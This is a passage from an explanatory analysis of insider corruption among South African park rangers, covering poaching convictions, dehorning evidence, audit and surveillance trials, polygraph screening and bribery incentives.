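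Most of the convictions have been for killing rhinos or possessing weapons, so the evidence doesn't show what poachers paid for rangers' help. In September 2025, the National Prosecuting Authority announced sentences of 14 years each for Freedom Mabilane and Tshifiwa Ramunashi, the two field rangers on patrol in 2018 when tourists heard shots. They said they had fired at an elephant that was attacking them. Being on patrol gave them an innocent explanation for being there with a rifle, which an outsider would not have had. But investigators found a dead rhino and cartridge cases three kilometres from the place the rangers had named. GPS data put the men at the scene, the cartridge cases matched their firearm, and their clothing had the rhino's DNA on it.

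In April 2026, the Skukuza court convicted two gate guards, Nyiko Gumede and Nomsa Ndlovu, and a mechanic, Ludwick Mhlaba. Police had rung the last number dialled on a phone left near a dead rhino and pretended to be corrupt rangers who would hand over the horns for cash. Gumede answered and agreed to the exchange, according to *Former park protectors turned poachers sentenced in Skukuza court* (Majola, 2026). All three turned up in the same vehicle. They claimed colleagues had framed them, but Daily Maverick reports that the arresting officer had not known who they were when he planned the operation. The guards got 12 years each and the mechanic 10. Majola dates the rhino's killing to October 2020 and Daily Maverick to 2021.

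These sentences are severe, but they came five to seven years after the crimes. For someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, a punishment seven years away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. Dismissal can be quicker, as when the park sacked the two Stolsnek rangers within months of their arrest.

Even dismissal is not certain. In February 2019, rangers caught two colleagues on duty with an unlicensed rifle and a silencer. The park dismissed them but had to take them back because of procedural problems, and employed them as general workers until their trial ended in December 2022, according to defenceWeb's *Seven years jail for Kruger rangers guilty of poaching-related actions*. Each then received seven years in prison. In the models, a guard who is caught loses the job premium, but these two still had jobs in the park more than three years later.

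### Rodney Landela and the low-pay explanation

Rodney Landela joined SANParks as a general worker in 2001 and rose to regional ranger, in charge of about a hundred field rangers and five section rangers. Senior colleagues called him the "crown prince" and expected him to become head ranger, so he stood to lose his prospects of promotion as well as his salary.

Landela denied killing the rhino and said somebody had framed him and the veterinary technician arrested with him. He testified that he had locked his rifle in his office safe the night before, that the two men were out looking for sick wild dogs, and that he got the rhino's blood on himself while examining the carcass. Three state witnesses said he had been under guard as a suspect and had never been allowed near the carcass. Tracking data also showed the technician's vehicle close to the site for more than 25 minutes before rangers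 reported the shots, according to Daily Maverick. The court convicted both men on 9 October 2026, according to *Former ‘Crown Prince of the Kruger’ found guilty of rhino poaching* (Kockott, 2026). A week later it sentenced each to ten years.

The verdict did not establish Landela's motive. He was convicted of illegal hunting and of possessing a firearm with intent to commit a crime. Prosecutors had withdrawn four of the original six charges, including conspiracy and theft of the horns, according to SAnews' *SANParks welcomes guilty verdict in decade-long rhino poaching case* (2026). He may have worked for a syndicate, poached on his own account or given in to a threat. SANParks blamed greed, but Landela never admitted the crime and so never gave a reason for it.

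He was also well paid only by the park's standards, since a single horn was worth more than a year of his take-home pay. The case is good evidence that a better salary and a promising career don't always prevent corruption. We can learn little from it about whether a raise would help keep a field ranger honest when he owes money to a loan shark, or about how common corruption is among senior staff.

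Seniority can also make an insider harder to catch. Landela kept official firearms in his safe and helped plan patrols. After his sentencing, the chair of parliament's environment committee called for stricter control of firearms and patrol information, according to allAfrica's *Committee Welcomes Sentencing of Former Kruger Ranger Rodney Landela for Rhino Poaching*. Suppose a field ranger has $44,000 to lose and a 10% chance of being caught, while a senior ranger has $150,000 to lose but only a 2% chance of being caught, because he knows where the patrols will be. The senior ranger's reservation bribe is then $3,000, compared with $4,400 for the field ranger. Raising the senior ranger's chance of being caught to 10% would raise his reservation bribe to $15,000. To get the same result through pay alone, he would need to have five times as much to lose.

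### What rangers tell researchers

Individual cases can't show whether rangers with worse working conditions are generally more corrupt. In *Understanding the impact of working conditions on ranger vulnerability to corruption*, Lebon, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for a pattern in survey answers from 6,101 government rangers in 25 countries, collected between 2016 and 2019. They scored each ranger on corruption using questions about accepting bribes and poaching for profit, then compared the scores with measures of job motivation, satisfaction and commitment. The scores reflect what rangers think of corruption, including how serious they consider it, and not whether they have taken part.

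Across the whole sample, the researchers found no significant link between the score and working conditions, except a weak one with job commitment among women (a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In Latin America, however, the correlation with commitment was 0.27, so commitment accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. In both Africa and Latin America, rangers who felt more secure in their jobs tended to be less tolerant of corruption.

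Lebon and colleagues' results are too weak to support their claim that better working conditions are a critical anti-corruption measure. A ranger who likes his employer may give more favourable answers to every question. The researchers' concept of security also combines money with physical safety, so the survey can't isolate the effect of pay.

Rangers' own attitudes were more closely related to what they thought their colleagues believed, with a correlation of 0.49 overall and about 0.77 in Latin America. This would fit Olken's idea that corruption spreads once enough colleagues are corrupt, but people who excuse bribery may also like to think that everyone else excuses it. The overall figure is also slightly puzzling, because the correlation was 0.74 among men and 0.36 among women. Most rangers are men, so the overall figure should probably be closer to 0.74.

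Rangers also had good reason to give respectable answers, since their employers helped collect the data. Most said that bribery is a serious offence, but a ranger who takes bribes loses nothing by saying so. Their answers are some evidence of what they think they ought to believe, but very little evidence of what they do.

For *'Such Misconducts Don't Make a Good Ranger'*, Moreto and colleagues confidentially interviewed almost a third of the rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park about which rules rangers break and why. Interviewing such a large share makes it less likely that a few disgruntled rangers dominate the findings, although the worst offenders may have been the least willing to talk. Moreto, in *Occupational stress among law enforcement rangers*, combined interviews with direct observation at a protected area in Uganda. Observation can help check complaints about working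 conditions, but it is less useful for detecting bribery because few rangers would take a bribe in front of a researcher.

Self-reports are therefore better for finding out how collusion happens, and what rangers consider normal, than for measuring how common it is. Researchers can get a more honest count by giving each respondent a die to roll in private. Anyone who rolls a one must answer "yes" when asked whether they have taken a bribe, anyone who rolls a six must answer "no", and everyone else is told to answer truthfully. A "yes" incriminates nobody because it may have come from the die. If 30% of rangers answer "yes", about 17% did so because they rolled a one. The remaining 13% came from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, which implies that about 20% of all rangers have taken a bribe. The method works only if rangers trust that nobody can see the die, and they may not in a park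 where colleagues no longer trust one another.

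## Removing the reward: a comparison of rhino reserves

Reserve managers can make a corrupt ranger's help less valuable by cutting off the rhinos' horns before poachers arrive. A vet sedates the rhino, saws off both horns above the growth plate, and gives an antidote to the sedative. The horns grow back, so reserves repeat the operation about every 18 months. Dehorning leaves poachers with less to gain, and so less to offer rangers in bribes, without changing rangers' pay or the chance of catching a corrupt one.

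*Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dehorning with conventional protection in Kruger National Park and ten smaller reserves nearby. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos there between 2017 and 2023, about 6.5% of the population each year. From 2017 to 2021, the reserves spent at least $74 million on protection, or about $3,120 a year for each rhino. Most of this went on rangers, tracking dogs, access controls and cameras, which contributed to more than 700 arrests.

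### How the researchers compared the measures

The researchers had data for every three-month period on how much poaching occurred in each reserve and how intensively the reserve used each of 11 protective measures. Their first statistical model estimated whether poaching was lower where a reserve used more of one measure, after adjusting for the other ten. It allowed for some reserves always losing more rhinos than others, and for poaching being higher everywhere in some years. Because one of the 11 measures could easily look effective by chance, the model also pulled weak estimates towards zero.

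The second model covered only dehorning. Seven reserves had each dehorned almost all their rhinos within a month or two: two reserves in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022. The researchers estimated how much poaching changed when each reserve dehorned its rhinos, allowing for any existing trend. A fall in the price of horn or the arrest of a major syndicate boss might coincide with one of these dates, but probably not with all three. The researchers also confirmed that no other measure changed abruptly at the same time.

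The comparison would have been more convincing if a random draw had decided which reserves dehorned first. Managers chose the dates themselves, and if they acted after an unusually bad few months, some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

Dehorning every rhino on a reserve reduced poaching by about 75% in the first model (plausible range 57% to 87%) and 78% in the second (38% to 92%). Even a 38% reduction would be a large effect for one measure.

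Dehorning was also cheap. Eight reserves, including Kruger, dehorned 2,284 rhinos at about $570 per operation, or roughly 1.2% of the protection budget. Most dehorned rhinos would have survived the following year anyway, so the cost per rhino saved was higher, at about $7,100. Full coverage would also cost more than 1.2% of the budget, because no reserve kept all its rhinos dehorned for the whole seven years. Repeating the operation every 18 months costs about $380 per rhino a year, or 12% of what the reserves were spending on each animal.

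### Why patrols showed no effect

Kuiper and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of any of the other ten measures from zero. They point out that their data were also compatible with real benefits, which the study may have been too small to detect, so the result does not show that rangers are useless. Eleven reserves over 28 quarters give at most 308 observations, and some of the measures tended to rise and fall together.

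The reserves also never stopped patrolling, and had more than 500 anti-poaching rangers in the field at any given time. Jasper Eikelboom, a Dutch ecologist quoted in Science News' *Preemptively cutting rhinos’ horns cuts poaching*, said this makes it hard to compare patrols with dehorning. Reserves went from dehorning almost no rhinos to dehorning almost all of them within weeks, whereas patrols only became somewhat more or less intense. We therefore learn very little from the comparison about how much poaching there would be without patrols.

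Cause and effect may also run in both directions. A reserve that is losing many rhinos has reason to hire more rangers, so heavy patrolling can coincide with heavy poaching even if patrols save rhinos. The model adjusts for reserves that always have more poaching, but not fully for managers who respond to a bad month by adding rangers.

Still, the result is hard to dismiss, because several authors work for the reserves, including Kruger's head ranger, Cathy Dreyer, and had little reason to play down their own patrols. Dogs, aircraft and cameras did help rangers find and arrest poachers, sometimes before they had killed anything. But an arrest may not keep a poacher away for long. According to the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Minister Dion George on rhino poaching* (2025), many suspects who get bail commit more crimes, often involving rhinos.

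### How corruption affects detection and dehorning

Kuiper and colleagues think corruption partly explains why detection did so little. Kuiper writes in *Dehorning rhinos tips the balance against poaching*, an article for general readers, that corrupt police and reserve staff gave offenders inside information on where the dogs, cameras and rhinos were. Such a leak can defeat several measures at once, as well as any cameras added later if the same insider learns where they are.

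The study did not test this explanation. The researchers had no measure of how often staff in each reserve leaked information, so they could not check whether cameras worked better where there were fewer leaks. They based their account of how each measure might fail on interviews and workshops with managers and other experts. They also had records of staff dismissed after failing lie-detector tests, which suggest that collusion occurred but not how many rhinos were lost because of it. They name poverty, demand for horn and weak courts as other likely reasons that poaching persists, but they could not tell from their data how much each contributed.

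Poachers entered the reserves less often after dehorning. This supports the idea that a smaller reward deters poachers, but we would expect the same fall whether or not any of them had inside help.

The case for dehorning as a defence against corruption therefore depends mostly on economic reasoning, which is fairly strong. In the earlier example, a thief could pay insiders up to $20,000 for help with an asset worth $50,000, given a 70% chance of success and other costs of $15,000. If dehorning leaves a stump worth $10,000, the expected revenue falls to $7,000. The thief would then lose money even if the ranger helped for free, so there is no reason to offer a bribe.

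Dehorning that leaves some horn behind protects a reserve only partially. If the stump and regrowth are worth $25,000, poachers would offer a ranger at most $2,500. That is too little for a ranger who wants $4,400 to open a gate, but more than enough for one who would sell a tip for $880. If a reserve falls behind on dehorning, rangers could therefore start selling tips again before they start opening gates.

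Dehorning also looks cheap compared with a pay rise. In the same example, deterring a $20,000 offer through pay alone took an extra $15,600 a year for each guard, which would be $7.8 million a year for 500 rangers. By Kuiper's figures, about 2,600 rhinos were left in the region in 2023, and dehorning all of them every 18 months would cost about $1 million a year. The salary figures are invented, but the gap is wide enough that dehorning would probably still be cheaper with more realistic ones. A pay rise might bring other benefits, such as better recruits.

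Insiders can still tell poachers which rhinos the vets missed, or which have grown the most horn since the last operation. They may also be able to steal the removed horns, which keep their value in storage. Namibia alone had an estimated 6.45 tonnes of white rhino horn in stock when it asked to sell it legally, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Ezemvelo says war on rhinos continues, supports regulated trade to curb poaching* (2026). At the 2022 consumer prices that Rademeyer cites, that stock would be worth $113–135 million. A locked store is much easier to watch than two million hectares of bush, but the people with keys face a greater temptation than any field ranger.

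Kuiper and colleagues give other examples of making theft less rewarding or removing the opportunity for it. Conservationists in Cape Town paint indigenous trees to discourage people from stripping the bark for medicine. In Venezuela, researchers took parrot chicks out of their nests each evening and returned them in the morning, and poaching fell sharply. Reducing consumer demand for horn would lower its price, so syndicates could not afford to pay rangers as much. Sihle Mkhize, who heads the agency that runs Hluhluwe-iMfolozi, a large reserve in KwaZulu-Natal province, would like a legal international trade in horn, which he thinks could reduce poaching and raise money for reserves. Legal trade might lower the price, but it could also make poached horn easier to pass off as legal.

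### Dehorned rhinos that poachers still killed

Poachers killed 111 dehorned rhinos during the study, 107 of them in Kruger in 2022 and 2023. Vets cannot cut below the growth plate, so they leave 5–15 cm of horn. Only 50–55% of Kruger's rhinos had been dehorned in the previous 18 months, and poachers killed horned and dehorned rhinos there at similar rates.

Even so, Kruger's overall poaching rate fell from 7.5% to 3.4% a year after dehorning. Perhaps poachers who have tracked a rhino through thick bush shoot it whether or not it has been dehorned, but the lower average reward discourages them from making the trip. Or the decline may have been due less to dehorning than to the shrinking number of rhinos, which made each one harder to find.

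Using data from all the reserves, Kuiper and colleagues estimated that a horned rhino had a 13% chance of being poached in a given year and a dehorned one 0.6%. The lower figure is difficult to generalise because in Kruger, where dehorning made little difference to which animals died, a dehorned rhino's risk must have been several times higher. The 0.6% also cannot be a simple average over every dehorned rhino, because 111 deaths would come to 0.7% a year even if all 2,284 had been without horns for the full seven years. The calculation presumably gives the small reserves, where dehorning worked best, more weight than their rhino numbers justify.

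Poachers can also go elsewhere. A poacher who moves next door counts as a success for the reserve he left, even if he kills just as many rhinos. Within the study area, total poaching was lower when the reserves had dehorned more rhinos, so the poachers did not all move to a neighbour. But some seem to have left the area. In the first half of 2023, poachers killed 42 rhinos in Kruger and 143 in KwaZulu-Natal, whose largest rhino population still had its horns. The government statement *Forestry, Fisheries and Environment on decrease of rhino poaching* (2023) described this as a continuing move away from Kruger.

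During the study, poachers could look for horned rhinos instead of dehorned ones. Eikelboom suggests that if almost every rhino in southern Africa were dehorned, poachers might go back to killing as many as before, this time for the stumps. Kuiper and colleagues also expect that poaching for stumps would continue if poachers faced no risk, so they recommend combining dehorning with patrols.

### Poaching since the study

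Hluhluwe-iMfolozi provided a further test when it began dehorning about 1,000 rhinos in April 2024. Poaching there fell from 35 rhinos in April to fewer than ten a month from May to September. The agency that runs the park credits several measures, including cameras, sensors and lie-detector tests. But its new protection strategy began only in August 2024, so dehorning is the most likely reason for the immediate fall. In October, syndicates started to target dehorned rhinos, and the province lost 27 that month before an anti-poaching team intercepted the group responsible. The other measures may therefore explain more of the later fall in the park's losses, from 198 in 2024 to 63 in 2025.

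The table shows official counts of poached rhinos. The 2026 figures come from *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* (Bega, 2026).

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Aug 2025 | Jan–Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 499 | 420 | 352 | 248 | 230 |
| Kruger National Park | 78 | 88 | 175 | 123 | 114 |
| KwaZulu-Natal province | 325 | 232 | 97 | 67 | 29 |

The number of rhinos poached in South Africa fell by 16% in 2025, but Kruger's losses almost exactly doubled. *Rhino killers shift their sights back to Kruger National Park* (Daily Maverick, 2026) reports that conservation sources in KwaZulu-Natal said dehorning and better security in the province had driven poachers back to Kruger. KwaZulu-Natal lost 135 fewer rhinos than in 2024 and Kruger lost 87 more, so even if displaced poachers accounted for the whole increase in Kruger, they offset less than two-thirds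 of KwaZulu-Natal's reduction.

The timing fits this explanation only loosely. Kruger lost 67 rhinos in the first 11 months of 2024, about six a month. It then lost 21 in December and 17 in January. Dehorning in Hluhluwe-iMfolozi had started eight months before this surge. The syndicates may have needed time to find new contacts in Kruger, or they may have moved only after the setback in October.

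Other officials emphasised the value of the horn that remains after dehorning. Bruce Leslie, a SANParks regional ranger quoted in EWN's *35 rhinos poached in Kruger National Park since beginning of 2025* (2025), said poachers had switched to hunting rhinos whether or not they had been dehorned. The University of Oxford's *Study finds dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching* describes the killing of rhinos for stumps and regrowth as a growing challenge in 2024 and 2025. Eikelboom's argument implies that this would happen as horned rhinos become scarce.

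The government also suspects insiders. It reported links between the December surge and staff who had failed lie-detector tests. Madhomu, summarising the government's figures for the news site African Insider, reports that Kruger dismissed seven people after follow-up investigations. Both explanations could be true, because a syndicate that arrives from another province needs local information, and Kruger's rhinos may have carried enough horn to make that information worth buying.

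By 2025, Kruger had probably lost most of the benefit recorded during the study. If the whole region still had about 2,600 rhinos, 175 deaths would be nearly 7% of them, close to the park's poaching rate before dehorning. Kruger's losses in the first eight months of 2026 were 7% lower than a year earlier, but the monthly average was about twice that of 2024. KwaZulu-Natal's losses fell by more than half over the same period.

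Poachers do not seem to have moved to Namibia, which lost 91 rhinos in 2024, 43 in 2025 and 24 in roughly the first nine months of 2026 (The Namibian, 2026). Some may have moved within South Africa, however. Losses outside Kruger and KwaZulu-Natal rose from 58 in the first eight months of 2025 to 87 in the same months of 2026, an increase about three-quarters as large as the fall in KwaZulu-Natal. In *S. Africa's rhino conservation gains highlight need for sustained protection* (Ncube, 2026), Donovan Jooste of African Parks, a charity that manages reserves in 13 countries, says that criminal networks are quick to exploit weaknesses and that reserves cannot deal with them one at a time.

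## Tests of audits, surveillance and staff screening

Reserves dehorn rhinos to make them less valuable to poachers. Owners who can't make their assets less valuable can try to catch more of the insiders who help thieves. In economic models the owner can raise the probability of detection at will, but real owners have to buy audits, cameras and lie-detector tests, which change insiders' behaviour only if insiders expect to be caught. Extra spending on detection had no measurable effect on rhino poaching around Kruger, but reserves may have spent more because they were losing more rhinos, which could hide an effect. The better studies of monitoring avoid this problem because who was monitored more closely depended on chance or a supplier's timetable.

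### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In 2003, hundreds of villages on the Indonesian island of Java were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. Each typically had a grant of about $8,800. Elected village teams bought the materials and hired the workers. They could steal by billing for rock that never arrived, or for labour that villagers had given free. A government agency audited about 4% of such projects.

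*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised trial in 608 of these villages. Officials in 283 of them learned before building began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. To measure theft separately from the audits, engineers dug ten holes in each road and estimated how much material it contained, while surveyors collected local prices and wages. Some sand blows away on any building site, so Olken also built four short test roads to measure losses without theft.

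Villages with the normal audit risk could not account for 27.7% of their spending on the roads, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. The difference is 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%, though estimates range from 4.8 to 9.1 points depending on the analysis. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visits, since villages that were audited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their audit.

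Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but usually a breach of procedure, such as a missing receipt or a purchase without written bids. Such findings embarrass officials without proving theft, and prosecutors rarely pursued village officials, so the detection probability, meaning the chance of being caught and punished, was far below 100%. Village heads facing an election within two years had more to lose from a bad report, and Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending in their villages to about 6%.

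Some of the corruption may have changed form. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30% of households had such work. Relatives of village officials also tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs, which looks more like favouritism than officials hiring people they trusted to build a better road.

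Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. His team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and attendance rose by about 40%. Theft of wages fell, but theft of materials did not, and total losses barely changed. A labourer gains directly from exposing a stolen wage, whereas the loss from a thin layer of gravel is spread across all the villagers. By the same logic, an employer who relies on staff to report each other's thefts probably needs to give them an incentive to do so.

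Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for less money. He cites an experiment at a call centre as evidence of diminishing returns.

### Phone workers and waiters

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment at a company whose staff phoned people to ask for donations. Workers earned more if they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company rang back a sample of the supposed donors, and the researchers varied how closely it appeared to be checking. Many workers invented more pledges when checks seemed rarer, as the economic models predict. Many others did not change their behaviour. Some of them would presumably never cheat, but any who cheat whatever the risk are a concern for an owner.

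Software can monitor every employee all the time. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied a program that searches restaurants' sales records for signs of theft by waiters. In the most common trick, a waiter takes cash for a drink, moves that drink on the computer to another table that has ordered the same thing, and pockets one of the two payments. The program sent managers a weekly report naming the waiters behind the most blatant cases.

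The study covered 392 American restaurants in five chains, all of which adopted the program within about two years. The adoption dates depended on the installation team's travel schedule and not on how much each restaurant was losing, although they were not randomly assigned. The supplier also ran the program on older records, so the researchers could see thefts from before managers had the reports.

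Recorded theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant, and the reduction was larger in the third month than in the first. Almost all of the reduction came from waiters who stayed and stole less. Managers were reluctant to fire people because training replacements is expensive. Waiters with recorded thefts became more likely to leave, but not in the two weeks after a report named them, so most seem to have left by choice, perhaps for restaurants where stealing was easier.

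Weekly sales rose by $2,975, or about 7%. Pierce and colleagues think that waiters who could no longer steal worked harder for tips. A drop in theft that the program couldn't prove may also have raised sales, but sales rose by about 124 times as much as recorded theft fell, so this could explain the whole increase only if the program missed more than 99% of the theft it prevented. The restaurants also began ranking waiters by productivity at the same time, which could have raised sales but probably wasn't the main cause, because bartenders, who weren't ranked, improved by similar amounts.

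The program recorded only six kinds of trick. Waiters who knew this could have switched to taking food or bottles from the storeroom, and the researchers could not have detected that theft. The 22% figure may therefore overstate the fall in total theft.

Recorded theft also fell by only five or six cents for each hour a waiter worked, so the study doesn't show how someone would respond to an offer worth years of pay. It was too short to show what happened once waiters noticed that managers seldom fired anyone. In Buenos Aires, the prices hospitals paid began to rise again when purchasing managers realised that the audits had no consequences.

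### Lie-detector tests in South African parks

Rangers who sell the locations of patrols leave no sales records to search, so South African parks have tried giving rangers lie-detector (polygraph) tests. An examiner asks questions while sensors record the ranger's breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating. Large changes can be a sign of lying, but honest people who are frightened of the test may react the same way.

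SANParks first approved a policy on lie detector tests in January 2017, according to The Citizen's *War on rhino poaching*, but was still preparing to roll it out in 2024. The law was one obstacle. Flanagan (2021), in *Kruger rangers face lie tests to catch rhino poachers*, reports that South Africa's constitution forbids testing anyone without their consent. SANParks' spokesman said in defenceWeb's *Lie detector tests coming for SANParks rangers* that it could make testing a condition of new contracts, but that existing staff had to volunteer or be covered by a collective agreement.

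Corrupt staff can decline voluntary tests. A manager might treat refusal as suspicious, but honest staff also have a good reason to refuse if they think the test is unreliable.

By 2025, Kruger was testing staff and had linked failed tests to its surge in poaching the previous December. The Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment said follow-up investigations had at first led to disciplinary action against two employees. The investigations eventually led to seven dismissals. If all seven left within about a year, that was twice the park's average rate between 2009 and 2021.

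This suggests that the tests gave investigators useful leads. It is weaker evidence that the tests are accurate, because investigators followed up the people who had failed, and might also have found links to poaching among those who passed if they had looked as hard. The dismissals would be easier to interpret with a count of the people who failed but turned out to have done nothing wrong.

Nobody can isolate the effect of the tests from poaching figures either, because so many things changed at once. Kruger's losses doubled in 2025 despite the tests, but they might have risen further without them. Africanews' *South Africa reports 16% drop in rhino poaching for 2025* (2026) lists mandatory polygraphs for law-enforcement staff among the measures that officials credit for the country's progress. But *352 rhinos illegally killed in South Africa in 2025*, by the charity Save the Rhino, attributes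 the fall in losses at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi, in KwaZulu-Natal, to dehorning, camera traps and ranger welfare.

### What a failed test means

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Academies, found that polygraph tests about a specific incident can tell liars from truthful people much better than chance, though far from perfectly, if the liars have no training in beating the test. Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular crime to ask about. The review concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for US government agencies to rely on when screening employees for security risks.

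Even when a test seems fairly accurate, most of the people who fail it can be innocent if few of those tested are guilty. Suppose 80% of guilty people and 10% of innocent people fail. The table compares a park where one ranger in ten is corrupt with a large organisation that has two spies.

| | 400 rangers, 40 corrupt | 2,000 staff, 2 spies |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people who fail | 32 | about 2 |
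| Innocent people who fail | 36 | about 200 |
| Guilty people who pass | 8 | fewer than 1 |
| Chance that someone who fails is guilty | 47% | 0.8% |

In the park, a failed test is a reasonable basis for checking someone's bank records. Investigators would check 68 people instead of 400, and nearly half of the 68 would be corrupt. In the organisation with two spies, they would have to investigate about 200 people to find one or both spies. Adjusting the test so that fewer innocent people fail would also let more spies pass.

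Retesting everyone who fails would help a great deal if the errors were random. In the park, about 26 guilty rangers and four innocent ones would then fail both tests. But someone who fails the first test because of anxiety will probably be at least as anxious during the second, so the improvement would be smaller.

The tests could also deter people. Without a test, the guard with $44,000 to lose has a 10% chance of being caught. If he expects to take one, and investigators prove a quarter of the cases in which a guilty person fails, that chance rises to 28%, and the smallest bribe he would accept rises from $4,400 to $12,320. This effect depends on investigators proving cases after a failed test, which Kruger has struggled to do. Flanagan reports that by 2021 SANParks had brought criminal charges against 43 staff with suspected links to poaching and secured one conviction.

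Dismissing everyone who fails a screening test would avoid the need for proof, but many honest rangers would lose their jobs. If an honest ranger has an independent 10% chance of failing each annual test, only about 35% of honest rangers would keep their jobs for ten years. Honest rangers who expect to be dismissed anyway have less reason to turn down a bribe.

### Staged bribes and bank statements

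An employer can also test honesty by having somebody pose as a criminal and offer staff a bribe. In theory, even a few fake offers can make real ones much less attractive. Suppose that a guard gets a real offer once every 10 years on average and a staged one once every 20 years, and can't tell them apart. One offer in three is then a trap. With the same $44,000 at stake and a 10% chance of detection after a real bribe, the guard should refuse anything below $26,400. For 500 guards, this would take about 25 staged offers a year, which would probably cost much less than a general pay rise with the same effect.

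There seems to be no trial of staged offers comparable to Olken's trial of audits, so the case for them rests on this kind of reasoning and on professional judgement. According to Ngwenya, Kruger's integrity plan calls for a fair and transparent testing system, but that is not evidence that such testing works. The calculation also assumes that the fake offers are convincing. Real syndicates may spend months befriending a ranger or threaten his family, which an employer can hardly do. Rangers might soon learn that an offer from a stranger is a test.

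The sting that caught two Kruger gate guards and a mechanic followed a crime, so it tested particular suspects rather than staff in general. According to Daily Maverick, the officer wore a device that recorded the handover on audio and video, and one of the guards had chosen the meeting place. The recording meant that the evidence did not rest only on one person's word.

Don English, SANParks' head ranger, said in 2024 that bank statements directly linked 16 of the 18 field rangers in one section of Kruger to syndicates, according to The Citizen. That is better evidence than a failed polygraph, because a payment from a known criminal needs an explanation. But investigators may have examined that section because they already suspected it, so we can't tell from this result how well routine checks of all staff would work. Nobody seems to have tested whether routine checks deter bribery.

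Insiders can evade such checks by taking cash or using relatives' accounts. The checks can also implicate honest rangers who have borrowed from loan sharks or received unsolicited payments from syndicates. Regular checks might still help a ranger who receives an unwanted payment if he could report it before the syndicate used it to blackmail him.

### Rotation, phone bans and working in pairs

Hendrick Sithembiso, a former trainer, told Ngwenya that he wants anti-poaching teams to rotate, in addition to posting rangers away from home. Laboratory evidence gives some support for rotation. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Abbink compared bribery games in which the same briber and official met every round with games in which the pairs kept changing. Rotation reduced both the bribes and the harmful decisions that officials made in return. Without a continuing relationship,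 neither player could count on the other to return a favour.

When a park rotates its rangers, the syndicate's agents can look for the next ranger posted to the area. Rotation also teaches a corrupt ranger where the rhinos are in his new section, and it takes from an honest one the local knowledge that makes him good at tracking poachers. It probably works better against people who depend on long relationships, such as a guard with a regular buyer, than against those who could sell a single tip to anyone.

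Only professional judgement supports phone bans. A former ranger told Ngwenya that a private employer had banned phones during operations, but that corrupt colleagues always carried theirs and pretended to take pictures or scroll while passing information to syndicates. This shows that a ban is hard to enforce, although if it were enforced, carrying a phone would itself be suspicious. Sithembiso wants rangers to use radios instead. Kruger's spokesman replied that nothing in labour law suggests the park should keep employees' phones.

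Radios have an advantage over phones because colleagues can listen in. On the morning of his arrest, Rodney Landela insisted on driving off to find a phone signal, saying he wanted to speak to a manager privately and not over the open radio channel. The field ranger who had stopped him pointed out that both phone and radio worked where they stood, according to Daily Maverick. But a ranger who meets armed poachers may need a phone if the radio fails.

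In a laboratory test of the two-person rule, the simplest form of multi-party authorisation, Schickora (2011), *Bringing the Four-Eyes Principle to the Lab*, found more corruption when two officials had to decide together than when one decided alone. Discussion seemed to help the pairs agree on the profitable choice. Student volunteers playing for small sums may have less to fear from a partner than real employees do, since a colleague can report an employee and end their career.

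How well the rule works depends on who is paired. If 40 of 400 rangers are corrupt and a computer pairs them at random, about 1% of pairs will have two corrupt members. In the section where English said 16 of 18 were involved, the figure would be 78%. If rangers can choose their own partners, corrupt ones may find each other even where they are rare. The rangers who killed a rhino on patrol in 2018 were working as a pair, so having a second person there did not protect the animal.

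The rule may be more useful for locks than for patrols. If Landela's office safe had taken two people to open, he would have had to persuade a colleague or use another gun. The colleague could also have confirmed or denied his story that he had locked the rifle away.

### Monitors who take bribes

The people who do the monitoring may also take bribes. A Kruger manager asked Ngwenya what happens if syndicates infiltrate the staff who run the surveillance stations. Olken notes that if monitors take bribes, extra audits might only move money from one official to another.

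Monitoring can still deter theft when the monitor is corrupt. Suppose an auditor catches the guard with $44,000 to lose and demands $22,000 to keep quiet. The guard still loses money by getting caught, so with a 10% chance of detection his reservation bribe falls from $4,400 to $2,200. Monitoring deters him less if he can buy protection in advance. If the auditor promises to overlook everything for $500, the guard will help any thief who offers more than that.

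The Indonesian auditors seem to have been reasonably honest. Olken's engineers filled in the same checklists without sharing their results, and the two sets of scores tended to agree. Villages with better administrative scores from the auditors also had less money missing. But this was a single round of audits, and Olken warns that officials might find it easier to bribe auditors they meet repeatedly. He suggests rotating auditors often, or auditing less and punishing more severely.

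In another part of his experiment, anonymous comment forms reduced losses when schools distributed them, but not when neighbourhood heads did. The heads apparently weakened this check without bribing anybody, by giving the forms to villagers who were likely to praise the project. An owner who wants honest reports should therefore not let the people being monitored help collect them.

Landela was a monitor himself, and prosecutors argued that his control over deployments made him valuable to syndicates, according to Kockott. When field ranger Samuel Ndlovu stopped the car at gunpoint, Landela tried to take charge. He sent the driver away, got into Ndlovu's vehicle, turned down its radio and told Ndlovu to drive off.

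It failed partly because a corporal followed the other car and saw it make a sudden U-turn. Trackers then found Landela's rifle and the horn under a thorn bush nearby. He also couldn't alter the vehicle's tracking data or the laboratory's DNA results. Records that a senior insider can't alter, and subordinates who will act against him, probably deter corrupt monitors more than another layer of supervision does.

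### Monitoring and resentment

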